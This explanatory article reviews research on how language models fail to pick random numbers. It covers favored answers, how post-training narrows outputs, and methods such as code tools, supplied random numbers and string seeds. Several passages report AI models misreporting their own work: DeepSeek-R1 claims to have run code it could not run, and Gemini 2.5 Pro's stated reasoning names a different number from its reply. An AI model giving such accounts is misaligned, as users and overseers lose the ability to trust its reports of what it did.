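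When picking a number from 1 to 10, most models preferred 7 in most languages, but the strength of the preference varied. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 answered 7 in 100% of requests in English, 92% in Hindi, 80% in Russian, 57% in French, 54% in Spanish and 34% in Japanese. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) preferred 5 in Chinese, and Llama 3.1 (2024) preferred 8 in Chinese and Russian. An assistant's picks in English are therefore a poor guide to how random it will seem to someone using it in Japanese.

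The models also avoided the ends of each range. Between 1 and 10, only DeepSeek-R1 ever gave 1, 2 or 10, and only rarely. Between 1 and 100, four of the six models stayed almost entirely between 20 and 90. This resembles the preference for middle positions in lists. People do much the same. Coronado-Blázquez cites surveys in which people favored 7 between 1 and 10, and numbers containing a 7, such as 37 and 73, between 1 and 100.

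Coronado-Blázquez argues that the models seem to have learned which numbers people name when asked for a random one, and aren't just repeating the numbers they saw most often in training. If they were just repeating those numbers, they would usually answer 1, the most common leading digit in real-world data. His explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since he compared the models' answers with surveys and not with their training data. It also doesn't cover DeepSeek-V3.2, which picked 1 most often in later tests by Jang and colleagues.

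A higher temperature helped some models and barely affected others. When asked in Chinese for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini (2024) always gave the same one at a temperature of 0.1 and gave six different ones at 2, but about 10 to 15% of its replies at 2 contained nonsense text. Mistral 7B (2023) hardly changed its answers. Gu and colleagues varied the temperature of Qwen3 models (2025) from 0 to 2 and couldn't get an acceptable sample at any setting. At temperatures from 2.5 to 10, the models still failed and often no longer put their answers in the required format.

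Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably help either. Coronado-Blázquez read the chains of thought of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model sometimes took several minutes to pick a single number, and it considered the digits of pi, the current time, imaginary dice and the number of letters in a word. In more than 60% of cases it proposed a Python program, and it often claimed to have run it, although it couldn't run code. In many cases it then abandoned these methods and picked a number by "instinct". Its picks were among the two most varied sets in the study, but it still chose some numbers far more often than others.

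The reasoning can even end on a different number from the reply. In one example from Gu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) answered 8 although, according to the summary of its reasoning, its internal generator had produced a 3. A description of a random number generator in an assistant's reasoning therefore isn't evidence that one ran.

Skipping the reasoning can make matters worse. Without it, Qwen3-8B answered 42 to every request for a number from 1 to 100.

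These figures may not hold for consumer apps, because the researchers mostly sent prompts through developer interfaces or ran the models on their own computers. Coronado-Blázquez noticed that the Gemini app's usual answers differed from those he got through the developer interface, and he couldn't determine why.

### One draw at a time or many at once

The results so far come almost entirely from independent requests. To compare these with batches, researchers often use a goodness-of-fit test, which gives a p-value, the probability that a perfect sampler would produce draws at least as far from the target as those observed. A very small p-value is strong evidence of a mismatch. Gu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (2025) on three targets, with 1,024 independent draws each: the digits 0 to 9, decimals between 0 and 1, and a normal distribution (the bell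 curve). The largest of the twelve p-values was about 2 × 10⁻⁴².

However, a p-value doesn't measure the size of the error. With 1,000 flips, a coin that lands heads 56% of the time will usually fail a test for fairness at the 1% level, though few users would mind such a coin. A failed test result therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of how far the picks are from random.

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 target distributions. These ranged from a weighted coin to distributions with rare but very large values. For each distribution, they compared 1,000 independent draws with a batch of 1,000.

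| | Independent requests | Batch generation |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | Passed 1 of 15 | Passed 6 of 15 |
| Median model | Passed 0 of 15 | Passed 1 of 15 |
| Models that passed none | 10 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

Independent requests missed their targets by nontrivial distances. One target was a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Seven of the 11 models had a Wasserstein distance of 0.29 to 0.32 from it, and a model that always answered 1 would score about 0.3. For decimals between 0 and 1, every model's distance was about 0.15 or more, while always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. The best batches came within about 0.01 of that target.

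Batches matched simple distributions better than complicated ones, and longer batches weren't always better. Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 (2025) for batches of 50 to 2,000 draws from a normal distribution. As batch size increased, the draws got closer to the target at first, but beyond 1,000 they moved steadily away from it.

The researchers also report that, for independent requests, the distance from random rises slowly as the sample grows. This is harder to explain, because the distance should settle at a fixed value. They tested only two models, so the rise may be due to chance.

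#### What earlier draws do to later ones

Batches do better because the model can use its earlier draws to balance later ones. Gu and colleagues isolated this effect by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for one digit at a time and listing all the previous digits in each new prompt. The digits came out in nearly even proportions, unlike in independent requests.

But the draws were no longer independent. The model tended not to repeat recent digits, an effect that lasted for up to ten draws. Its chain of thought often included the correct statement that the earlier digits were irrelevant.

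The improvement also had limits. When the prompt showed only the latest digit instead of the full history, Gemini 2.5 Pro jumped back and forth between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2. Even with the full history, Gemini couldn't reproduce a normal distribution, and Qwen3-32B couldn't balance the ten digits. The method is slow because each request has to wait for the previous answer.

Batches can fail in more obvious ways. In one reply to a request for 1,024 random digits, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 40 plausibly mixed digits and then repeated the cycle 0, 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9 to the end. Another reply ended with hundreds of digits in counting order. Such lists would pass a goodness-of-fit test because each digit appears almost equally often. Some replies also ran well past the requested length, to more than 10,000 numbers.

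Short lists have a similar weakness. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of random numbers from 1 to 5, repeating each request 40 times. The total variation distance from an even spread was 0.60 for lists of one number, 0.24 for lists of two, and 0.00 for lists of five.

That last result is too good for random sampling, since even a perfect sampler would average a TV of about 0.06 over the same 200 numbers. GPT-4o probably put each number into each list exactly once, as if dealing five cards instead of rolling a die five times.

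The order of the picks was not random either. When the researchers requested ten lists of 20 numbers, all ten came out in nearly the same order. In lists of coin flips, heads and tails tended to alternate. A teacher who used such lists to decide which pupil answers next would call on everyone equally often, but the pupils would soon know who was next.

The start of a batch is the least random part, because the model has no earlier draws to balance against. Gu and colleagues compared the first number in each of many batches from Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that these numbers clustered on a few values, much as single answers do. Asking for ten numbers and using only the first is therefore no better than asking for one.

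## How tuning narrows the range of answers

The models in those tests had all gone through post-training, and most of the skew appears at that step. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) compared 15 tuned models with their base models, all with publicly available weights and at most 8 billion parameters. The prompt asked for a random integer from 1 to some limit, and Ansari computed the exact probability of each answer from the model's scores instead of counting replies. With a limit of 30, every tuned model's distribution was farther from uniform than its base model's. Six of the 15 pairs show how much the results varied.

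| Model | TV from uniform, base | TV from uniform, tuned | Favorite, base | Favorite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

After tuning, Gemma 3 4B gave 17 a probability of 0.9996, which puts its total variation distance (TV) from uniform close to 0.967, the maximum for 30 numbers. Its base model had given 17 slightly less than the uniform probability of 1/30. In Qwen3 1.7B, 17 was the base model's most likely number, but tuning cut its probability from 0.18 to 0.0004 and raised that of 15 to 0.993.

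Base and tuned models can't take the same prompt, which weakens the comparison. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Ansari showed them two solved examples first. Ansari gave the tuned models only the instruction and started their reply with "Answer: ". Some of the difference in results could come from these formats.

### The numbers that disappear

Tuned models almost never pick certain kinds of number. The base models Ansari tested chose the two ends of the range, 1 and the upper limit, 30 to 60% as often as a typical number in between, while the tuned models almost never chose them. The base models treated multiples of 10 much like other numbers. The tuned models chose multiples of 10 inside the range 12% as often as a uniform sample would when the limit was 20, 6% as often when it was 30, and almost never when it was 100. In a 100-ticket raffle drawn by such a model, tickets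 1, 50 and 100 would have practically no chance. The tuned models also favored odd numbers, but this was consistent across models only when the limit was 100.

The models shared a favorite number only in short ranges. Ansari tested most tuned models with two prompt formats, which made 33 tests for each range. The favorite was 3 in 30 of them when the limit was 5, and 7 in 28 of them when the limit was 10. In longer ranges, no number was the favorite in more than 42% of the tests. The most common favorites were 14 when the limit was 20, 17 when it was 30, and 42 when it was 100. Tuning doesn't push every model toward the same number, since it raised the probability of 17 in ten of the 15 pairs and lowered it in five.

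People avoid some of the same numbers. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka (1976) looked into why in *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*. According to Ansari, they asked 558 passersby for the first number that came to mind between 0 and 9. Across this survey and three earlier ones, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. When the range was 20 to 29, 27.7% said 27, but when it was 70 to 79, only 15.5% said 77.

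The writer Leslie describes two more variations. Only about 17% of people chose 7 from the range 6 to 15, and a similar share chose it from 0 to 9 when the researcher casually added "like 7". People therefore don't seem attached to 7 itself. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people look for a number that will seem spontaneous. They conjectured that 7 seems spontaneous because every other digit is even, a multiple of 3, at an end of the range or in its middle.

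Tuned models fit this account only partly. They avoid the ends and, in the longest range, favor odd numbers, but they don't avoid the middle, and their favorite between 1 and 5 is 3. Round numbers play no part in Kubovy and Psotka's account, but their surveys could hardly have revealed a habit involving them, because the only multiple of 10 in ranges like 0 to 9 and 20 to 29 is at an end.

The bigger difference is how strongly the model favors one number. A model that copied people faithfully would answer 7 about three times in ten, whereas GPT-4o did so in 97% of replies. Human habits could explain which numbers a model favors, but not why it gives one of them nearly every time. Ansari suggests that post-training data may carry these habits but didn't test the idea. OLMo-2 would be a good model to test it on, since its developers released its full training pipeline.

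### Games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found similar narrowing in games and creative writing. For Llama 3.1 at two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters, they compared the base model with four tuned versions. One was Meta's own. The other three came from the Tulu project, which released a version after each successive stage of tuning: supervised tuning (training on example replies), preference tuning, and reinforcement learning.

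When asked for an integer from 0 to 10, the base model slightly favored 7, and the tuned versions favored it much more. The larger models were more skewed than the smaller ones. In lists of ten numbers, the base model most often produced three repeats, as truly random lists do, while every tuned version most often produced none.

In the games, the opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and the program searched the one the model was most likely to choose. The results below are for the larger models.

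| Player | Rock-paper-scissors: wins minus losses, in percentage points | Hide-and-seek: rounds escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 85.7% |
| Base model | −15.0 | 75.5% |
| Tulu, supervised tuning only | −21.3 | 53.1% |
| Tulu, after preference tuning | −34.0 | 34.9% |
| Tulu, final version | −33.6 | 33.2% |
| Meta's tuned version | −50.1 | 31.0% |

The base model was the hardest to exploit, though a random player would have been even harder. In rock-paper-scissors, the tuned versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

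For the creative test, West and Potts had the larger models write four-line poems on everyday topics such as coffee and sleep. Paid raters compared poems by the base model and two of the tuned versions. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant one, and it won only one contest on overall preference. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). Four contests are a small sample, but the result suggests that a model trained on ratings like these might learn to favor pleasantness over originality.

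### Which stage of training does it

Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 7B at successive stages of training against five target distributions: an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven splits over five options. The average total variation distance from the target was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

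Jang and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids the prompt problem in Ansari's comparison by keeping the prompt fixed. They took the change that tuning made to each of the model's parameters, multiplied all these changes by the same factor, and added the results to the base model. A factor of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 makes each change 25% larger than in the model the developers released.

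| Tuning update | Factor 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, supervised tuning | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all post-training | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The average TV grew with the size of the update. Since only the parameters changed, the prompt format can't explain the increase. This is the most direct evidence that tuning causes the collapse, at least in these two models.

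More training isn't harmful in itself. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and was then trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, without instruction tuning. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The tuned model's average was 0.540.

Base models are not reliable samplers either. The base versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 averaged a TV of about 0.20 over the five targets, and all three had a TV of 0.30 or more on both uneven five-option splits. Tuning helped once, lowering Llama's TV on the 70/30 split from 0.15 to 0.02. A developer who went back to a base model would therefore reduce the skew but not eliminate it.

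The OLMo-2 stages build on one another, so these figures show where the error accumulates but not what each stage would do alone. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) partly separates the effects of the stages, because the developers of Olmo 3 released several versions of the model. The Think and Instruct versions went through all three stages with different data, while RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The paper measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, across 15 tasks that include summaries, math, code and stories.

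| Version | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The first three columns of figures give the change in variety, in percentage points of the base model's variety. Think lost most of its variety at the first stage, where it learned from reasoning written by two other models. Instruct's example replies came from more sources. Karouzos and colleagues think the breadth of the data explains the difference, but Instruct's supervised stage also started from Think's parameters instead of the base model's, which could have contributed.

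Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it didn't hurt users. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of coding problems and 83% remained on a test of following format instructions. RL-Zero's stories were varied but only about as good as the base model's, while Think and Instruct beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons.

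Turning off Think's chain of thought didn't restore the variety. On story prompts, Think used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but its stories were more alike in content.

### How reward training changes the odds

Reinforcement learning pushes a model toward answers with a high reward. Many methods subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The training then maximizes

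average reward − β · Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y))

Here p(y) is the model's probability of answer y, p₀(y) is the reference model's, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible result, where r(y) is the reward and ∝ means "proportional to":

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Adding probability to answer y increases the reward at a rate of r(y) and the penalty at a rate of β·log(p(y)/p₀(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer. At the optimum, the difference between these two rates must be equal for all answers, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would still help. Solving for p(y) gives the formula.

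A small difference in reward can make one answer much more likely than another. If the reference model gives 7 and 4 equal probability but 7 receives 0.2 more reward, tuning makes 7 about 7 times as likely as 4 when β is 0.1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 0.05. When two answers receive the same reward, their ratio stays as it was in the reference model, so raters who score every number alike don't correct that model's preference for 7.

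Without the penalty, the optimal model always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if its lead is narrow. If several answers tie, always giving the same one earns the same average reward as choosing evenly among them. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the pressure toward collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward; the penalty only counteracts that pressure.

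The formula is a mathematical result about ideal training, which real training doesn't reach. Direct preference optimization, a common form of preference tuning, aims at the same kind of optimum without a separate reward model. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, however, used no penalty, and it slightly increased Think's variety, so reward training doesn't narrow every model.

#### A taste for familiar text

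The formula explains how a reward difference becomes a skew, but not why one of several equally good answers should earn more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper named after the prompting method it introduces, propose that raters prefer text that feels familiar. They call this typicality bias and model it by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = true quality + α · log p₀(y)

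The reference model learned from a great deal of human text, so a high p₀(y) serves as a measure of familiarity. The number α is the strength of the bias. With this reward in the formula for the optimum, answers of equal true quality end up with probabilities

p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Raising probabilities to a power above 1 favors the answers that were already more likely. If the reference model splits 60/40 between two answers and γ is 6, the result is about 92/8. If the choice is among ten numbers, and the reference model gives 7 a probability of 0.16 and splits the rest evenly, the tuned model would give 7 about 74% of the time. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to one sixth, but it is built into the model.

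To check whether the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a collection of replies with human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the reply that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

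This is good evidence that raters prefer familiar text, but weaker evidence that this preference causes mode collapse. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more probable. The estimates of α also use the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so inserting 0.57 into the formula does not give γ for a real model.

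Under this theory, a base model's favorite answer should remain the favorite after tuning, because a power above 1 never changes the order of the answers. In Ansari's figures for the range up to 30, the favorite stayed the same in only 3 of the 15 pairs. Typicality bias could still have sharpened the models after supervised tuning had reordered their answers, but sharpening the base models can't by itself have produced the new favorites.

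### Does the base model predict the favorite?

When the range goes up to 10, base and tuned models usually favor the same number. The number 7 was the favorite in 11 of Ansari's 16 tests of base models and in most tests of tuned ones. For longer ranges, Ansari concludes that a base model's favorite doesn't predict the tuned model's.

Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, found a closer link by testing more than one prompt. They gave the OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 models 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a prime number below 50. For each task they began the reply in 100 ways, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each opening.

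The base models' odds varied greatly with the opening. After supervised tuning, nearly all the openings led to the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model had already produced for some opening. Samanta and colleagues call this randomness crystallization and compare the matching distribution to the seed from which a crystal grows. In most tasks, preference tuning and reinforcement learning then further increased the probability of the seed's most likely answers. The main exception was picking a number from 1 to 500, where the answers were spread too thinly for the researchers' measures to work well.

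This doesn't contradict Ansari, who used a single prompt format for the base models. A model that favors 19 after one opening may favor 17 after another. But Samanta and colleagues identified each seed after tuning, by choosing whichever of the 100 distributions was closest to the tuned model's. With that many candidates, one may be close by chance. They leave open whether anyone could predict the seed before tuning.

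They also found that a seed from one family's base model could match the other family's tuned models, and they suggest that the task and the language data determine which distribution tuning settles on. Similar tuning could also explain the match, since the developers of OLMo 2 reused much of the Tulu 3 recipe. The comparison to crystals describes the pattern well, but it doesn't explain why supervised tuning settles on one distribution rather than another.

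### Why human preferences can't be the only cause

People who first discussed mode collapse blamed it on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human ratings supply the reward. In 2022 a researcher writing as Janus described mode collapse in OpenAI's text-davinci-002 in a post first titled *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. Janus then learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on that model and shortened the title to *Mysteries of mode collapse*. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

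That episode is stronger evidence against the training method as the cause of the narrowing than against the raters' preferences. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate samples that people had rated highly, so those preferences still shaped what it learned.

The newer evidence is stronger. In OLMo-2, about 41% of the total rise in TV came during supervised tuning, before any preference tuning. Jang and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, whose average TV rose from 0.20 to 0.45. Its developer describes supervised tuning but no RLHF. Supervised tuning involves no reward, so the mechanism Zhang and colleagues propose can't operate at this stage.

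Human preferences may still influence Olmo 3 Instruct indirectly, because some of its training examples came from GPT-4 and other tuned models, which had learned from human ratings. Nobody has yet trained otherwise identical models with and without such examples to measure their effect on random picks.

Supervised tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers, because training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those in the data. But if nearly every example of a random number is 7, the model learns to answer 7 nearly every time. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four small tuned models on the answers of real survey respondents. Before this training, three of the four were 1.6 to 2.9 times as repetitive as people, measured by how often two answers coincide. With enough survey data, all four came close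 to the human level.

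## Making one random draw, with and without tools

Training can bring a model's odds closer to the target, but someone who needs a coin flip today has to use the model as it is. The most dependable method is to get the randomness from outside the model, either by using code to make the draw or by having the model compute its answer from a random number that someone else supplies. Without either, the model can write a long, arbitrary string and compute its answer from that, which works well in some large models and poorly in small ones.

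### Running code

An assistant that can run programs should use a pseudo-random generator. One line of Python, `random.choice(["Ana", "Ben", "Chloe"])`, gives each name a probability of one third, regardless of the list's order or which name the model would have favored. Similar code can draw from a 70/30 split or a bell curve. The assistant still has to get the options and odds right, actually run the program, and report its result.

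The seed determines every number the generator produces. If a program starts Python's generator from the seed 42, the first number between 0 and 1 is always 0.6394 and the second is always 0.0250. Programmers fix the seed to repeat an experiment exactly, but models sometimes fix it where doing so makes no sense. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B for 1,024 random digits, it replied with a program that set the seed to 42, so everyone who ran the program would get the same digits.

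Python normally picks a new seed each time a program starts, unless the code sets one. This isn't always true in an assistant's sandbox, the isolated environment where its code runs. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run code to draw a digit from 0 to 9 in many independent requests. The programs were nearly identical and typically set no seed, yet the same values kept recurring. The researchers suspect that the sandbox fixes the seed whenever it starts.

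A user who makes a single draw can't detect this fault. The digit looks random and comes from a real program, but other users may be getting the same one. Anyone who tried the same request the day before a raffle could know who would win.

The draws became more reliable when the prompt also told the model to seed the generator afresh, for example with the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so consistently, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes left out the seeding line, so their results stayed skewed to varying degrees. The current time isn't an ideal seed, because the bias can return when many sessions start at almost the same moment.

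Python's `secrets` module avoids the problem because it gets its random values from the operating system and ignores any seed set for the ordinary generator. The assistant can write `secrets.choice(names)` instead of `random.choice(names)`. Gu and colleagues suggest a sampling tool that keeps running between requests, so that it continues one sequence instead of starting over. With either method, developers should run the same draw in 20 fresh sessions and look for repeats.

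Running code takes extra time, so an assistant that needs 500 draws should get them all from one run. Tool calls can also fail. When Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 two custom random-number tools, it often got the function names or arguments wrong.

#### Passwords and prize draws

An ordinary random number generator isn't good enough for passwords, because its numbers only have to look random and an attacker may be able to work them out. If a program seeds the generator with the time in whole seconds, an attacker who knows the day has only 86,400 seeds to try, and so at most 86,400 passwords, however long each one is. A secret seed doesn't fully solve this, because anyone who sees 624 successive full outputs of Python's ordinary generator can calculate all the later ones.

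Passwords need a cryptographic generator, such as Python's `secrets` module, because its past outputs give no practical help in predicting the next one. But a password that an assistant creates stays in the chat history, so a password manager is still a better place to create one.

A prize draw also needs an unpredictable generator, but the losers must be able to trust that the organizer didn't rerun it until a friend won. The organizer can make this possible by fixing the entries and the selection rule in advance. For a draw among 40 entries, the organizer publishes a numbered list and announces that tomorrow's six-digit lottery result will determine the winner. The winning entry's number is the remainder when that result is divided by 40, plus 1. Each entry wins for exactly 25,000 of the million possible results, and anyone can check the calculation. An assistant can help write the rules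 and do the arithmetic, but it shouldn't supply the random number.

### Converting a number from outside

Some assistants can't run code, but the software around them can put a fresh random number into each prompt. The model then only has to convert the number into a choice, using arithmetic with one right answer. Gu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the number 0.6394 and asked it to pick one of seven colors. Multiplying 0.6394 by 7 gives about 4.48, and dropping the decimals leaves 4. Since the count starts at 0, 4 is the fifth color on the list, purple.

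For uneven odds, the model gives each option a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability. In another test, the target probabilities were 0.2 for "left", 0.4 for "right", 0.3 for "up" and 0.1 for "down". "Left" then covers the numbers from 0 to 0.2, "right" 0.2 to 0.6, "up" 0.6 to 0.9, and "down" 0.9 to 1. The number 0.6394 would select "up".

A normal distribution takes more work. Given 0.0250, Qwen3-32B had to find the point with 2.5% of the bell curve below it, which is about 1.96 standard deviations below the mean. The user had requested a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model answered −24.96.

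Small models can't do this reliably. The table lists p-values for Qwen3 models of different sizes. A value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

| Parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9, equally likely | 0.00 | 0.0002 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Normal distribution | 2 × 10⁻²³² | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁸⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.78 |

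Models with at least 4 billion parameters could pick a digit, and those with at least 8 billion could also draw from the bell curve. The four larger models all scored exactly 0.23 on the digits, probably because they converted the same numbers correctly and so gave the same answers.

A developer who can supply a random number could often make the whole draw in code. Having the model convert the number into a choice is most useful when the options or odds aren't known until the model has worked them out. For example, a model playing a game may first work out that bluffing 30% of the time is the best strategy, then use a random number to decide whether to bluff this round.

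Each choice needs its own random number. If the software uses 0.6394 to pick both a color and a size, the two become linked, and some combinations will never occur. When people have a stake in the result, the order of the options has to be fixed before anyone sees the number, because anyone who arranges the list afterward can choose the winner.

Gu and colleagues also tested a longer method, in which the prompt gave the model a seed and the code of a small generator to work through by hand. The model had to multiply the seed by 1,103,515,245, add 12,345, take the remainder on division by 2³¹, and keep the last digit. Qwen3-8B got the digit right 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, but Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3%. The models did poorly on a similar generator for the normal distribution, which requires a second multiplication of very large numbers.

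This route also has a hidden flaw if each seed is the request's number plus a constant, as the researchers suggest. Seeds 1 to 6 give the digits 0, 7, 2, 9, 4 and 1, and even and odd digits keep alternating because the multiplier and the added number are both odd. A caller who can supply properly random seeds can more easily supply random numbers for direct conversion.

### Computing the choice from a random string

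Without a code tool or a supplied number, the model has to produce the randomness itself. Misaki and Akiba's String Seed of Thought prompt tells it to first write a complex-looking string with no obvious pattern, then compute its choice from the whole string, writing out the steps. A long string contains many small random choices, all of which are used in the calculation. In a coin flip, strings that lead to heads look no different from strings that lead to tails, so a model's bias toward heads is unlikely to affect the result.

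Suppose the string is K7q and there are five options, numbered 0 to 4. In ASCII, a standard numbering of characters, K is 75, 7 is 55 and q is 113. These add up to 243, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the model picks option 3, the fourth on the list. For a 70/30 choice, the model can divide by 10 instead and pick the first answer if the remainder is 0 to 6 and the second if it is 7 to 9. Here the remainder is again 3, which gives the first answer.

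The prompt doesn't specify this calculation. Misaki and Akiba classified 1,200 of DeepSeek-R1's replies and found that it most often used the sum-and-remainder method for even odds. For uneven odds, it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies each character's code by a different power of a fixed number before adding, so the order of the characters also affects the result.

#### When the method works in theory

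Misaki and Akiba prove an upper limit on the error of the sum method. Let M be the number of options, which is a prime number in the simplest version, and assume that the n characters are independent. Let tᵢ be the total variation distance (TV) from uniform of the remainder that character i alone would leave. The TV of the final choice from uniform is then at most

(√(M − 1) / 2) · (2t₁) · (2t₂) · … · (2tₙ)

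Each character with a TV below one half makes this limit smaller. For the limit to be small, the string must be long and most of its characters must not be heavily biased. With five options and a TV of 0.25 for every character, the limit is 0.125 after three characters and about 0.001 after ten. A tester who counts a finite number of replies will also see the usual sampling error.

The strings a language model writes don't fully meet the condition, because each character depends on the earlier ones. A second theorem allows this dependence if every character always has at least some minimum chance of coming next. However, it covers a different calculation, which uses a formula picked at random from a suitable family. Both theorems assume that the model does the arithmetic correctly.

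#### Results against a pseudo-random generator

Misaki and Akiba compared the method with a plain request on five models, using a pseudo-random generator as a benchmark. The table shows the average TV from the target over ten sets of 100 draws. The two targets were a coin that lands heads 30% of the time and a choice among nine options, one with probability 0.36 and the others with 0.08 each.

| Model | 30/70 coin, plain | 30/70 coin, with string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, with string |
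|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| o4-mini | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Pseudo-random generator | 0.040 | | 0.128 | |

QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which write long chains of thought, came about as close to the targets as the generator did. GPT-4o improved a lot but still clearly missed the targets. Sets of 100 draws can't reveal small biases, so these results don't show that any model matches a generator exactly.

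Misaki and Akiba also tested String Seed of Thought by having a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that look for patterns, in matches of 100 games. With the method, the model's average score stayed near zero, as a random player's would. It scored lower when they only told it to vary its moves according to the best mixed strategy, and it lost consistently when it chose freely.

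Results were weaker for continuous distributions. For decimals between 0 and 1, the largest gap between the cumulative shares of DeepSeek-R1's draws and the target fell only from 0.220 to 0.187. A perfect sampler would average a gap of about 0.09 with the same number of draws.

#### How it fails

Accuracy depends on the length of the string. On the nine-option target, DeepSeek-R1's TV was 0.446 with 8 characters, hardly better than with a plain request. It fell to 0.222 with 16 characters and 0.141 with 24, but rose to 0.264 with 128. Misaki and Akiba attribute the rise to arithmetic errors, which become more likely as the string gets longer. Asking for about 24 characters is therefore a sensible starting point.

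A model can also ignore most of the string. The method made QwQ-32B slightly worse at simulating a fair coin, and Misaki and Akiba looked at 1,000 replies to find out why. The string began with 7 in 947 of them. In 50 replies, the model used only the first character to choose. That character was 7 in 45 of those 50, and 43 of the 45 came out tails. The prompt should therefore tell the model to use every character. It should also ask for the calculation in the reply, since a reasoning model may otherwise describe a derivation it never carried out.

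Small models often can't carry out the calculation. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B did much worse on a fair coin with the string than with a plain request, although the string improved their results on uneven targets. A version of Qwen3-4B with more reasoning training improved on all five targets.

#### Conflicting evidence on self-made seeds

Gu and colleagues found that when a model had to invent the seed for a generator, it favored certain seeds, which skewed the draws again. Jang and colleagues saw why when they prompted GPT-4o to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then convert it to A if it was at most 0.7 and to B otherwise. In all 200 replies, the number was between 0.23 and 0.65. GPT-4o converted it correctly each time, so it always answered A.

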